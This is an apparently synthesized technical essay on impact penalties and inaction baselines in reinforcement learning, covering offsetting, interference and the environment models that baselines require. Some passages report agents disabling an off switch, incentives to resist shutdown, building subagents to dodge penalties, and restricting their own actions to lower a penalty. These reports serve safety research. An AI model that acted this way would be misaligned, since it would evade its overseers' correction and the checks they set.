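# Estimating an agent's impact against an inaction baseline when the environment model is incomplete

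## Impact penalties, inaction baselines and environment models

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an artificial agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. An impact penalty lowers the agent's reward by an amount that grows with the difference its behaviour makes to its environment. Designers use the penalty to discourage side effects, which are changes that the task did not require and that nobody thought to forbid. The difference is usually measured against an inaction baseline, which is what would have happened had the agent done nothing. Since that course of events never takes place, someone has to simulate it, learn it or find a record of it. Which of these is possible depends on how much of the environment the agent can predict.

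*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains the example that later papers keep returning to. A designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. The reward does not depend on the vase, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer could subtract reward for broken vases, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and a list of everything worth sparing has no obvious end. Amodei and colleagues therefore consider penalising "change to the environment" in general. They expect this to help because side effects tend to push the world away from a status quo that may already reflect what people want, so an unplanned change is more likely to be bad than good.

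### States, rewards and values

A state is a complete description of the environment at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. At each time step the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The transition function p(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

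The agent learns to maximise its return, the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … of future rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. If the path through the vase takes 15 steps and the path around it takes 17, sparing the vase lowers the robot's return by 0.02 and brings no extra reward, so the robot breaks it.

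The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it acts as well as possible. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in s and acts as well as possible after that. An agent can learn Q-values by trial and error without estimating the transition function. After each step, the standard algorithm, Q-learning, moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the state just reached.

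The noop is the action of doing nothing for one time step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives it the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. The inaction policy is usually to take the noop at every step. A rollout is the sequence of states that a policy produces from a given state, usually in simulation. In an inaction rollout, the agent follows the inaction policy throughout.

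### The penalised reward and its two parts

At every time step, Krakovna and colleagues replace the task reward with

r(s, a) − β · d(s′; b)

where r(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the state that actually results, and b is the baseline state, which serves as the point of comparison. The deviation measure d turns this pair of states into a number, and β sets how heavily that number weighs against the task.

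In the robot example, any penalty worth more than 0.02 in discounted terms makes the detour the better path. The penalty can still allow damage that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs that are as hard to mend as a vase. Sparing the eggs would lose the agent the whole task reward, rather than the fiftieth it loses by taking the detour, so with a moderate β it will make the omelette. A hard constraint against ever making the starting state unreachable would rule out the omelette, however high the reward.

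A moderate β is hard to find in practice. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty in each environment and kept whichever performed best on a score that represented the designer's true preferences. No such score exists outside a test environment. A common procedure is to start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn that lowering it by a fixed step may jump straight from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it does harm.

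The baseline determines which changes count as the agent's. If b is the starting state, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, the agent will resist every source of change, including the natural course of events and the actions of other agents. An inaction baseline excludes these changes because they would have happened anyway. The two main versions are the initial inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing since the start of the episode, and the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state it would be in had the agent done nothing instead of its last action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise version. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) state explicitly that the baseline policy represents what happens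 by default, which may well be bad, and not a safe course of action.

The deviation measure settles how much a change matters. Relative reachability is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach the various states of the environment, compared with the baseline state. Attainable utility, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, made the basis of another measure, is the best return the agent could get from a state for a given auxiliary reward function, meaning a reward function other than that of the task. Krakovna and colleagues bring both measures under one form:

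d(s; b) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

The index x runs over a set of options, and Vₓ(s) measures how well the agent can achieve option x from state s. An option is a state to reach in relative reachability and an auxiliary reward function to maximise in attainable utility. The weights wₓ are usually chosen to give an average over the options. The function f determines which differences count: max(·, 0) counts only losses, while the absolute value also counts gains. If the option is to put flowers in the vase, Vₓ(s) is positive while the vase is whole and drops to zero when it breaks.

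A penalty's baseline and its measure of deviation are separate choices, and the 2018 experiments show that a poor choice of either can make the penalty fail. Krakovna and colleagues used gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves square by square. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both led the agent to take the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, the agent left it there. In another gridworld, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and the shortest path leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. A cruder measure, which recorded only how hard it had become to return to the baseline state, failed with all three baselines because pushing the box in any direction already incurred the maximum penalty. Relative reachability and attainable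 utility came close to the best possible score with all three.

The separation is not perfect. In the sushi world, the agent with the cruder measure left the dish alone even with the starting state as baseline, but only because the starting state was unreachable whatever the agent did. The penalty was therefore always at its maximum and had no effect on the agent's behavior.

### Three levels of knowledge

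Both b and d require prediction, so Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, list the world model as a separate problem from the baseline and the measure. They argue that no agent will ever have the world's true transition function, so it must compute the baseline and the deviation from an imperfect model. They found little written about the consequences. It helps to distinguish three levels of knowledge.

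An agent with a complete model can predict the outcome of every action in every state. It has p(s′ | s, a) for all actions a, or a simulator that samples from it. Most of the agents that Turner and colleagues tested in 2019 had perfect models of this kind and planned nine steps ahead.

An agent with an inaction model can predict only what follows the noop in each state. It has p(s′ | s, noop) or, if the environment is deterministic, a function that returns the next state. The 2018 experiments used this setup: the agent learned its task by Q-learning, and a perfect model supplied the outcomes of noops for the baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) includes something similar to an inaction model in the decision process itself. It adds a table of transition probabilities for the environment when the agent is not deployed, alongside the tables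 for each action.

An agent with no environment model cannot predict the results of either acting or doing nothing, so it has to rely on what it has learned from the transitions it has experienced. This is usual in reinforcement learning, since the transition function is typically unknown.

In a gridworld with four moves and a noop, a table of noop outcomes has a fifth as many entries as the full table, which is a modest reduction. An inaction model probably differs more from a complete one in the kind of knowledge it requires. Predicting what follows a noop requires knowing how conveyor belts, wind and other people behave, but not what happens when a robot's gripper closes on a glass. However, a model that predicts noop outcomes in each state must also cover states that only the agent could have brought about, such as a vase in mid-air. A model that covers only the undisturbed room will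 be inadequate for some purposes.

### Krakovna's remark

Victoria Krakovna, the first author of the relative reachability paper, distinguished between complete and partial models in a 2020 reply to a reader's comment. In July of that year Krakovna had published a post on LessWrong under the name Vika, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. Krakovna favoured the initial inaction baseline in the post but acknowledged that it lacks the Markov property, because finding the baseline state requires knowing how many steps have passed since the start of the episode, and the current state may not contain that information. Krakovna proposed two solutions. The first is to use a single state, drawn at random from the inaction rollout from the start of the episode, as the baseline. The second is to apply a single penalty at the start of the episode, based on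 a comparison between a rollout of the agent's own policy and the inaction rollout.

The reader presumed that the Markov property is desirable because it makes standard reinforcement learning methods easier to apply, and didn't see what comparing policy rollouts would gain, since a penalty on rollouts of the agent's policy depends on the whole policy. Krakovna agreed about the motive but answered that one can pick a random whole number N, run the agent's policy and the inaction policy for N steps each, and compare the final states, without averaging over all possible rollouts. Krakovna granted that this requires a complete model, which complicates standard methods, "while inaction rollouts only require a partial environment model", one that predicts the outcome of the noop in each state. Without a complete model, one can still sample a baseline state from the inaction rollout.

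Simulating the agent's policy requires a model of every action the policy might pick, whereas simulating inaction requires only a model of what happens under noops. Whether impact penalties differ in the same way in the models they require depends on when the agent computes them and on the deviation measure.

If the agent computes the penalty after acting, as in the formula above, it has already taken action a in state s and observed the result s′, so it doesn't need a model to predict s′. For the stepwise baseline, it needs only an inaction model to predict b, the state to which the noop would have led from s. The same model can account for delayed effects. In an example from Vika's post, the agent has just dropped a vase from a tall building, and the vase is still intact in s′. The agent can run the inaction policy forward from s′, where the vase goes on to hit the ground, and from b, where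 it never fell, because both runs involve only noops.

A planner is worse off because it needs a complete model. It scores candidate actions before taking any of them, so it must predict the result of each candidate as well as the result of the noop. Krakovna's single penalty at the start of the episode is an extreme case of planning, because the agent has not yet acted. If one computed the penalty at step N instead, the agent's actual run would be a rollout of its policy, and one would not need a model to produce that rollout. But the penalty would then depend on the step count again, which is the problem Krakovna set out to fix.

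An agent that waits to observe an action's impact learns it only by taking the action, so some vases will break during training. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) acknowledge in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* that an agent using their method can still make serious mistakes before it has finished learning. Waiting also requires the agent to see the whole state. A robot that can't see behind itself doesn't observe the full outcome of its action, and needs some model to infer the rest.

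The deviation measure requires V(b), but an inaction model yields only the baseline state b. V(b) measures how much of an option is open from b, which depends on everything the agent could do there. The agent must therefore either plan with a complete model or learn V from experience. The 2018 experiments estimated reachability from the transitions the agent had experienced, so the perfect noop model supplied only the baseline. A penalty on the plain distance between two states would avoid the need for V, but Turner and colleagues note that it does not distinguish moving a box from wedging it irreversibly in a corner.

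| Quantity | Complete model | Inaction model | No model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a candidate action, before taking it | yes | no | no |
| State that would follow the noop | yes | yes | no |
| Inaction rollout from the start or from an observed state | yes | yes | no |
| Simulated rollout of the agent's own policy | yes | no | no |
| V(s) and Q(s, a) | by planning or from experience | from experience | from experience |

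An agent without an environment model can still compute an impact penalty, because it can learn Q-values from experience alone. It can learn Q(s, a) and Q(s, noop) for an auxiliary reward function and use the difference between them as the penalty. Turner and colleagues did this in SafeLife, a test game with billions of states and random events.

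## Choosing what counts as inaction and when it starts

Someone has to choose the baseline state before an agent can estimate it, whatever method the agent uses. If nothing moves unless the agent moves it, the starting state and the initial inaction baseline are the same. They differ once the environment contains conveyor belts, wind or other people, and each of them then causes problems in some cases, as does the stepwise inaction baseline.

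### The starting state and interference

In the sushi gridworld of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent cannot bring the sushi back once the customer has eaten it. A penalty that compares the present state with the starting state therefore counts the meal against the agent, unless the agent takes the dish off the belt first. Taking the dish is interference, because the agent stops a process it did not start in order to lower its own penalty.

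The agent in the 2018 experiments learned by tabular Q-learning, storing a separate Q-value for each state-action pair. It trained for 10,000 episodes, acting at random less and less often over the first 9,000 and not at all over the last 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They combined each baseline with relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability, a cruder measure of how hard it is to return to the baseline. They also varied whether a measure discounted states that take longer to reach, and whether it counted only losses or all differences. They left out undiscounted attainable utility because of convergence problems. On their scale, 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the bad behaviour that the gridworld tests for.

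In the sushi world, the agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square, and it needs the same number of steps whether or not it disturbs the dish. With no penalty, it scored 0.8, so it mostly left the dish alone. Relative reachability and attainable utility penalties, measured from the starting state, lowered the score to 0, so penalties meant to prevent side effects made the agent disturb the dish more often.

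Krakovna and colleagues formalized this idea in 2020 by defining an interference incentive. Their definition sets the task reward to zero everywhere, so that only the auxiliary reward for avoiding side effects remains. There is an interference incentive if some policy then earns more from the starting state than the baseline policy does. The agent has no task that would justify departing from the baseline, so anything it gains by departing must come from the auxiliary reward.

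Their smallest example has two states. If the agent does nothing, the world moves permanently from x₀ to x₁. Its other action keeps the world at x₀. The agent earns auxiliary reward for being able to complete a later task, which has probability F(0) of being to reach x₀ and probability F(1) of being to reach x₁. Staying at x₀ keeps both tasks possible, and it earns more reward whenever F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99, this holds unless the later task is at least 100 times more likely to be x₁ than x₀. So an agent that is rewarded for keeping its options open, without an inaction baseline for comparison, will resist almost any irreversible change. In the sushi world, such an agent interfered once per episode, but never interfered when the same reward included an initial inaction baseline. When a neural network estimated the values, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the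 baseline and 0.05 times with it.

Using the current state as the point of comparison doesn't obviously help. A reader of Vika's post suggested comparing the outcomes of both acting and doing nothing with the current state. Alex Turner, first author on *Conservative Agency*, liked the idea but replied that it would give the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. In the current state the agent is running and could keep running, so letting someone switch it off counts as a large loss.

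### Initial inaction and offsetting

An inaction baseline doesn't penalize the agent for the customer's meal. But the initial version creates another problem, which the 2018 experiments showed by putting a vase on the belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Ideally, the agent takes the vase off and then stays put.

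In the inaction run, however, the vase breaks, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline and the agent is penalized for it at every remaining step. Once it has collected its reward, the agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it smash. Undoing its own earlier effect to return to the baseline is called offsetting.

| Deviation measure in the vase world | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
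|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | keeps vase safe | offsets | keeps vase safe |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | keeps vase safe | keeps vase safe | keeps vase safe |
| Relative reachability, discounted | keeps vase safe | offsets | keeps vase safe |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, losses only | keeps vase safe | keeps vase safe | keeps vase safe |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted, all differences | keeps vase safe | offsets | keeps vase safe |
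| Attainable utility, discounted, losses only | keeps vase safe | sometimes offsets | keeps vase safe |
| Attainable utility, discounted, all differences | keeps vase safe | offsets | keeps vase safe |

The results in the middle column depend on whether the measure penalizes the rescue. An undiscounted measure that counts only losses does not, because the agent could still put the vase back and break it, so no state has become unreachable. With discounting, the delay counts as a loss, because the states with a broken vase are now some steps further away than they are in the baseline. If the measure also counts gains, the intact vase is itself a difference from the baseline. The mixed result for attainable utility surprised Krakovna and colleagues, who attributed it to incomplete convergence.

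These results are better evidence of the harm a badly chosen penalty can do than of a penalty's benefits, since the agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in the vase world. A penalty had substantial damage to prevent only in the box world, where the agent with no penalty scored 0, and the choice of baseline there did not affect whether the penalty succeeded.

In a fourth gridworld, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the initial inaction baseline, agents penalized using relative reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses, but left it alone when the penalty counted all differences. This is presumably because the agent is off in the inaction run, so staying on can only add options. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains also discourages the agent from making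 changes that people would welcome.

Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect model of what happens after a noop, and left computing the baseline without a model for future work. Their results therefore compare the baselines only when the agent knows them exactly. A baseline that ranks well in that comparison could still do badly if it is harder to estimate than the others.

### Stepwise inaction and delayed effects

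The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset because it compares each action with a noop from the previous state. Once the vase is off the belt, a noop would leave it safe, so the agent receives no further penalty for having saved it. The agent is penalized for each transition once, when it receives any reward for that transition. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) gives much the same reasons for preferring this baseline: the agent is not penalized several times for one action, and it is not penalized for not acting.

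A baseline that replaces only the agent's last action with a noop can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a high building, then by the time the vase lands, replacing the last action with a noop would not have saved it. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts to penalize the agent for the breakage when it drops the vase.

With that addition, the stepwise baseline avoided bad behaviour in the sushi, vase and box worlds in the 2018 experiments when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility. The only other combination that did as well was undiscounted relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline. That measure does not penalize reversible changes, so a designer who wanted to discourage them too had to use the stepwise baseline.

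### Paying once for harm still to come

Two years later Krakovna and colleagues recommended the initial inaction baseline instead, because they had found delayed effects that rollouts do not handle properly. In their example, an agent must open the front door to leave the house and go to the store. If the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside, and the agent can prevent this by closing the door.

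Suppose that a broken vase counts for 1 and nothing else counts. The agent then pays as follows:

| Step | Stepwise with rollouts, door left open | Stepwise with rollouts, door closed | Initial inaction, door left open | Initial inaction, door closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the door | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the door or closes it | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Arrives at the store | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

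With the stepwise baseline, the rollout at the first step predicts the broken vase, and the agent receives the full penalty for it. That penalty applies whether or not the agent later closes the door, because the rollout simulates the agent doing nothing further. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing the door also adds none if the measure counts only losses, but if it counts all differences, the agent receives a second penalty, this time for saving the vase. With the initial inaction baseline, the comparison is always with a house in which nobody opened the door, so closing the door reduces the agent's penalty by 2.

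Vika's post makes the same point with a car that has to drive along a straight road. Once the agent accelerates, a noop keeps the car moving at constant speed. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing the road. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the agent receives no further penalty for running the light and would probably be penalized for stopping.

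Stopping at the light offsets the acceleration, and closing the door offsets opening it. In both cases the task requires an action that will cause harm later unless the agent undoes part of it. A baseline that removes every reason to offset also removes the agent's reason to prevent this harm. I think this is a more serious failing than the one with the vase on the belt, if only because so many ordinary tasks involve opening something and closing it again.

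Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on impact measures, argued that the pedestrian example shows an agent needs to know what things mean, since a dead pedestrian is a disaster, unlike a startled pigeon. Krakovna answered that the deviation measure should distinguish the two, and that hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than making a pigeon fly. The baseline only has to give the agent a reason to undo the delayed effect in either case.

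### The case for comparing with the start

Whether offsetting is good depends on whether the task was meant to produce the effect. The open door was a means of getting to the store, while the safe vase was the purpose of the rescue. A baseline alone can't distinguish these cases, so Krakovna proposed to allow all offsetting and rely on the task reward to protect the results of the task. In the vase world, the agent would receive a reward of 1 at every step the vase is off the belt, instead of a single reward of 50 for removing it. It would then lose 1 per step by putting the vase back. A penalty for a rescued vase large enough to make that worthwhile would generally have stopped the agent from rescuing it in the first place.

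For tasks where such a reward is impractical, Krakovna suggested restarting the baseline whenever the agent receives a task reward. The inaction run then begins with the vase already safe and continues with noops. This works only if rewards are sparse and the designer has not added small intermediate ones to guide learning. The method still needs inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to catch delayed effects.

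Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is complete. First, a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent pursue those states and ignore their side effects. Second, many tasks have no point of completion, and the agent just accumulates reward. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a new reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that offsetting remains unsolved. They suggest using a causal graph of the agent and its environment to protect whatever follows causally from the goal, while permitting offsetting elsewhere. This would require much more knowledge than a model of noops provides.

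Naiff and Goel consider a compromise between the two inaction baselines, in which the agent chooses a policy for a fixed number of steps and compares the result with the same number of steps of inaction. The agent then has a reason to close a door it opens within that window, but no reason to reverse changes made long ago. Reversing those could do severe harm because people may have made decisions that rely on them. The penalty still misses effects that appear after the window ends.

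Another drawback of the initial inaction baseline, the Markov problem, is that it depends on elapsed time. Early in the episode the vase in the inaction run is still on the belt, and later it is broken. An agent standing next to a rescued vase can therefore be in the same state at both times but receive different penalties. A Q-table with one entry per state and action cannot represent the difference. Adding the step count to the state would solve this, but in a 20-step episode it could make the table 20 times as large. Krakovna's two repairs, the sampled baseline state and the single comparison of rollouts, work without the step count. The stepwise baseline needs neither repair because it depends only on the previous state.

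### What doing nothing means

So far the agent has had an action that amounts to doing nothing, which gridworlds include by construction. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) instead defines inaction as the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. The activation signal travels along a wire through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that world has some probability. The AI has low impact if the world in which the signal gets through is similar enough to the world in which it is blocked. Designers can make the chance of blocking as small as they like, because the comparison uses probabilities conditional on whether the signal gets through, and these do not depend on how likely blocking is.

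A world without the agent is not quite the same as one where it takes only noops. A robot that does nothing in a doorway still blocks the door. Armstrong and Levinstein would put the AI in a sealed box, partly to hide whether it is active and to minimize the effects of its mere existence. They also admit that people who found the activation signal blocked would probably try again. Predicting the world without the AI therefore requires predicting what its designers would do, and a table of noop outcomes doesn't include that.

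Driving raises a different difficulty, because a car on a winding road will crash if the agent takes the noop. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an agent with the stepwise baseline would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Krakovna later described the opposite error in a comment on Armstrong's post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. With inaction rollouts, the agent can be penalized repeatedly for turning the wheel, even though this keeps the car on the road. Starting the inaction run at the beginning of the episode helps if the car was parked then, but not in a case that Lindner and colleagues raise, where the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

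The natural remedy is a better inaction policy, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues thought such a policy would be hard to define independently of the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe policy by hand, but add that this takes time and is not always feasible. Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what should normally happen, and treating the penalised agent as an improvement on it.

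With a default policy other than the noop, the agent has to predict the effects of that policy's actions. To know where following the road would have led, for example, it needs to know what happens when it turns the wheel. The model is still partial, because it has to cover only the action that the default policy would take in each state, but the agent can no longer learn it by doing nothing and observing the result. Krakovna's remark about partial models still holds, though the accompanying definition of a partial model as one that predicts the outcome of the noop no longer applies.

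There may be no neutral default. Philosophers and computer scientists have had the same difficulty in defining harm. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) requires a default action to determine whether something was harmful, but offers no general method for choosing one. People who ask whether a treatment harms a patient usually mean compared with no treatment or a placebo. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) considers a diner who keeps the money that would have been a waiter's tip. The diner harms the waiter only where waiters can expect tips, even though the waiter ends up with the same amount either way. The paper accepts that reasonable people can disagree about the default in cases of euthanasia, and therefore about the harm.

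When a reader asked whether a baseline should reflect what ought to happen, Krakovna replied that it only filters out effects the agent did not cause, and that specifying what should happen usually takes human input for each environment. That answer works well for the sushi example but less well for the winding road, where "follow the road" is a plausible default mainly because drivers ought to do it. Marklund and colleagues mention another reference point of this sort, which Kosoy proposed in 2021 and which uses the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. However, Kosoy's baseline is a standard for judging performance, not a state from which to measure impact.

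### Inconsistency over time and subagents

In July 2020 Armstrong argued that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. The example in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* is a robot on a grid with two buttons. The blue button gives the task reward. The red button gives only an auxiliary reward, and the robot is penalized whenever its ability to collect that reward changes. From n squares away, the red button is worth γⁿ. The total penalty for walking from seven squares away to three is γ³ − γ⁷, because the intermediate terms cancel when the penalties for each step are added.

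The direct path to the blue button takes 8 steps but passes within three squares of the red one. A 46-step detour stays at least seven squares away from it. If the robot can first block its own ability to move south, towards the red button, it does better than on either path. It incurs one penalty for losing that option, then takes the direct path without further penalty. The robot had no reason to go south anyway. The penalty is calculated using a hypothetical red-button maximiser, and only that maximiser would have made the moves the robot gives up.

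The follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2020), traced the inconsistency to the deviation measure rather than the stepwise baseline. Armstrong's earlier post had already extended the argument to the starting state and initial inaction baselines. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do with its available actions, so the agent can change the penalty by changing which actions are available. If the measure depends only on the actual state and the baseline state, and neither depends on which actions are available, the penalty is an ordinary reward function and the inconsistency disappears. Armstrong added that this distinction may be a formality, because an agent could put itself in a state where moving south has no effect. This technically changes the state and not the available actions, but the agent benefits just as much.

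The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer one baseline over another. One commenter thought the resulting behaviour might sometimes be desirable, if it led an agent to gain power in a narrow, specialised way rather than in general.

Armstrong's other objection, which concerns subagents (agents that the first agent builds), does bear on the baseline. With the stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing incurs no penalty, even while a subagent changes the world on its behalf. The initial inaction baseline compares the actual world with one in which the subagent never existed. The subagent's effects therefore count in full if the deviation measure is based on the world itself, for instance on a long list of variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

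Krakovna replied that a stepwise baseline without rollouts misses all delayed effects, so subagents pose no new problem, and that with rollouts the agent is penalized for the subagent's predicted effects when it builds the subagent. Armstrong accepted that rollouts help but doubted that they help enough. He argued that the agent is penalized only once, that the subagent can control its effects on the penalty very precisely, and that the total penalty may be lower than for almost any other useful course of action. Krakovna granted that an agent could gain in this way and connected it with the winding road, because building a subagent in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with an initial one, which spares the agent the repeated penalties for steering.

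The remaining protection also depends on the deviation measure. Naiff and Goel, summarising Armstrong's later work, report that an agent can use a subagent to avoid a penalty for gaining abilities, but not one for losing them, because relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can do. They regard subagents as one case of a wider problem, since an agent could also persuade a human to act for it.

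## Sampling rollouts with a complete environment model

Of Krakovna's two repairs for the Markov problem, the single comparison of rollouts demands more knowledge of the environment than the sampled baseline state. As Vika proposed, the designer draws N at random, simulates N steps of the agent's policy π and N steps of inaction from the initial state, and measures the deviation between the two end states. The average over many draws approaches

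P(π) = E[d(s_N; b_N)]

where s_N is the state after N steps of π and b_N is the state after N steps of inaction. The expectation covers the draw of N and any randomness in the policy or the environment.

The designer might need to model only a small part of the environment to simulate one fixed policy. But the policy changes throughout training, and a learning agent usually begins by acting almost at random. The simulation must eventually cover the effects of every push, grip and drop, and of whatever the agent does in the resulting states, which in practice requires a complete model.

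### A vase on a belt

Suppose that a vase on a belt will break at step 3 if nobody touches it, and that the agent takes it off at step 1. The agent can then leave the vase off the belt, where it is safe, or put it back at step 2, in which case it breaks at step 4. N is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The deviation is 1 if the vase is intact in exactly one of the two simulations, and 0 otherwise.

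| N | Vase after N steps of inaction | Vase if the agent keeps it off | Deviation | Vase if the agent puts it back | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intact | intact | 0 | intact | 0 |
| 2 | intact | intact | 0 | intact | 0 |
| 3 | broken | intact | 1 | intact | 1 |
| 4 | broken | intact | 1 | broken | 0 |

The expected penalty is 1/2 if the agent keeps the vase safe and 1/4 if it puts the vase back. So the procedure keeps the offsetting incentive of the initial inaction baseline, since it makes the same comparison at a random time.

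The task reward has to counter this, but a single reward R for taking the vase off the belt cannot. With a penalty weight of β, the agent scores R − β/2 if it keeps the vase safe and R − β/4 if it puts the vase back and lets it smash, so putting it back scores higher for every positive β. Krakovna proposed giving the agent a reward of 1 at each of the four steps if the vase is off the belt. Keeping the vase safe then scores 4 − β/2, putting it back scores 1 − β/4, and never touching it scores 0. The agent does best to rescue the vase and leave it off the belt when β is below 8, and to do nothing when β is above 8, so putting the vase back is never the best choice.

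Krakovna's comment does not specify the range of N, which also affects the penalty. If N never exceeds 4, the agent incurs no penalty for damage that first appears at step 5. With a longer range, the penalty covers more delayed effects, but offsetting also becomes more attractive. If N is uniform on 1 to 100, the penalty is 98/100 for keeping the vase safe and 1/100 for putting it back.

### An objective over whole policies

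Krakovna answers the reader's objection by saying that one can sample a rollout instead of averaging over all of them. This makes the penalty easier to compute, but it still depends on the whole policy. Training therefore has to maximise J(π) − βP(π), where J(π) is the expected task return and P(π) is a single penalty for the whole policy.

That fits some standard methods better than others. Q-learning needs a reward for each transition. Policy-gradient methods run the policy, score the run, and adjust the policy directly to make the actions in high-scoring runs more probable, so they can subtract the sampled penalty from the score of a simulated run. The reader's objection therefore holds against Q-learning, which Krakovna's own experiments used, but much less against policy gradients. However, a single score for a whole run gives little information about which action was at fault.

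The penalty also splits into steps. The draw of N does not depend on the run, so

P(π) = Σₙ Pr(N = n) · E[d(sₙ; bₙ)].

The agent could therefore receive each term of the sum as it reaches step n of a real run. The expected total would be the same, and this would require only an inaction model. Giving a single penalty at the start only partly solves the Markov problem, because it keeps the step count out of the reward function but the best policy may still depend on it. On the belt, for example, an intact vase adds to the penalty only from step 3 onwards.

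For one distribution of N, and without a baseline, the dependence on the step count disappears altogether. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent that does not know its true reward function until its designer reveals it at some random later step. If the designer does so with a fixed probability p at each step, the waiting time has a geometric distribution, and the time the agent has already waited carries no information about how much longer it must wait. They prove that the agent then does best by maximising an ordinary reward that depends only on the current state,

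R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V_R(s)]

with the discount factor reduced from γ to (1 − p)γ. Here R̄ is the average of the reward functions that the designer might reveal, and V_R(s) is the value of s under one of them. The agent trades reward now against its ability to earn reward under whatever it turns out to be asked to do.

Turner and colleagues also put their reward into a form that looks like an impact penalty with the initial inaction baseline:

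R̄(sᵢ) − p/(1 − p) · E[V_R(bᵢ) − V_R(sᵢ)]

where bᵢ is the state after i steps of a baseline policy. The resemblance is a little misleading. The agent cannot influence the value of bᵢ, so subtracting from it shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves the best policy as it was. That is why the result holds for any baseline policy at all. In the sushi world, an agent with this reward would have the same reason to grab the dish as an agent with no baseline. An initial inaction baseline can filter out what would have happened anyway only if the deviation measure is not a plain difference. Measures that count only losses, or that take the absolute value, meet this condition.

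Researchers have trained neural networks with penalties on whole policies. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) penalise the distance between the occupancy measures of the agent's policy and a base policy. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted distribution of the states and actions it visits, or equivalently the distribution of its state and action at a geometrically distributed step N. They estimate the distance by training a second network, a discriminator, on runs of both policies, so they don't need an environment model. With this penalty, the agents earned more of the true reward, which they were not trained on, in every environment tested, including simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose management.

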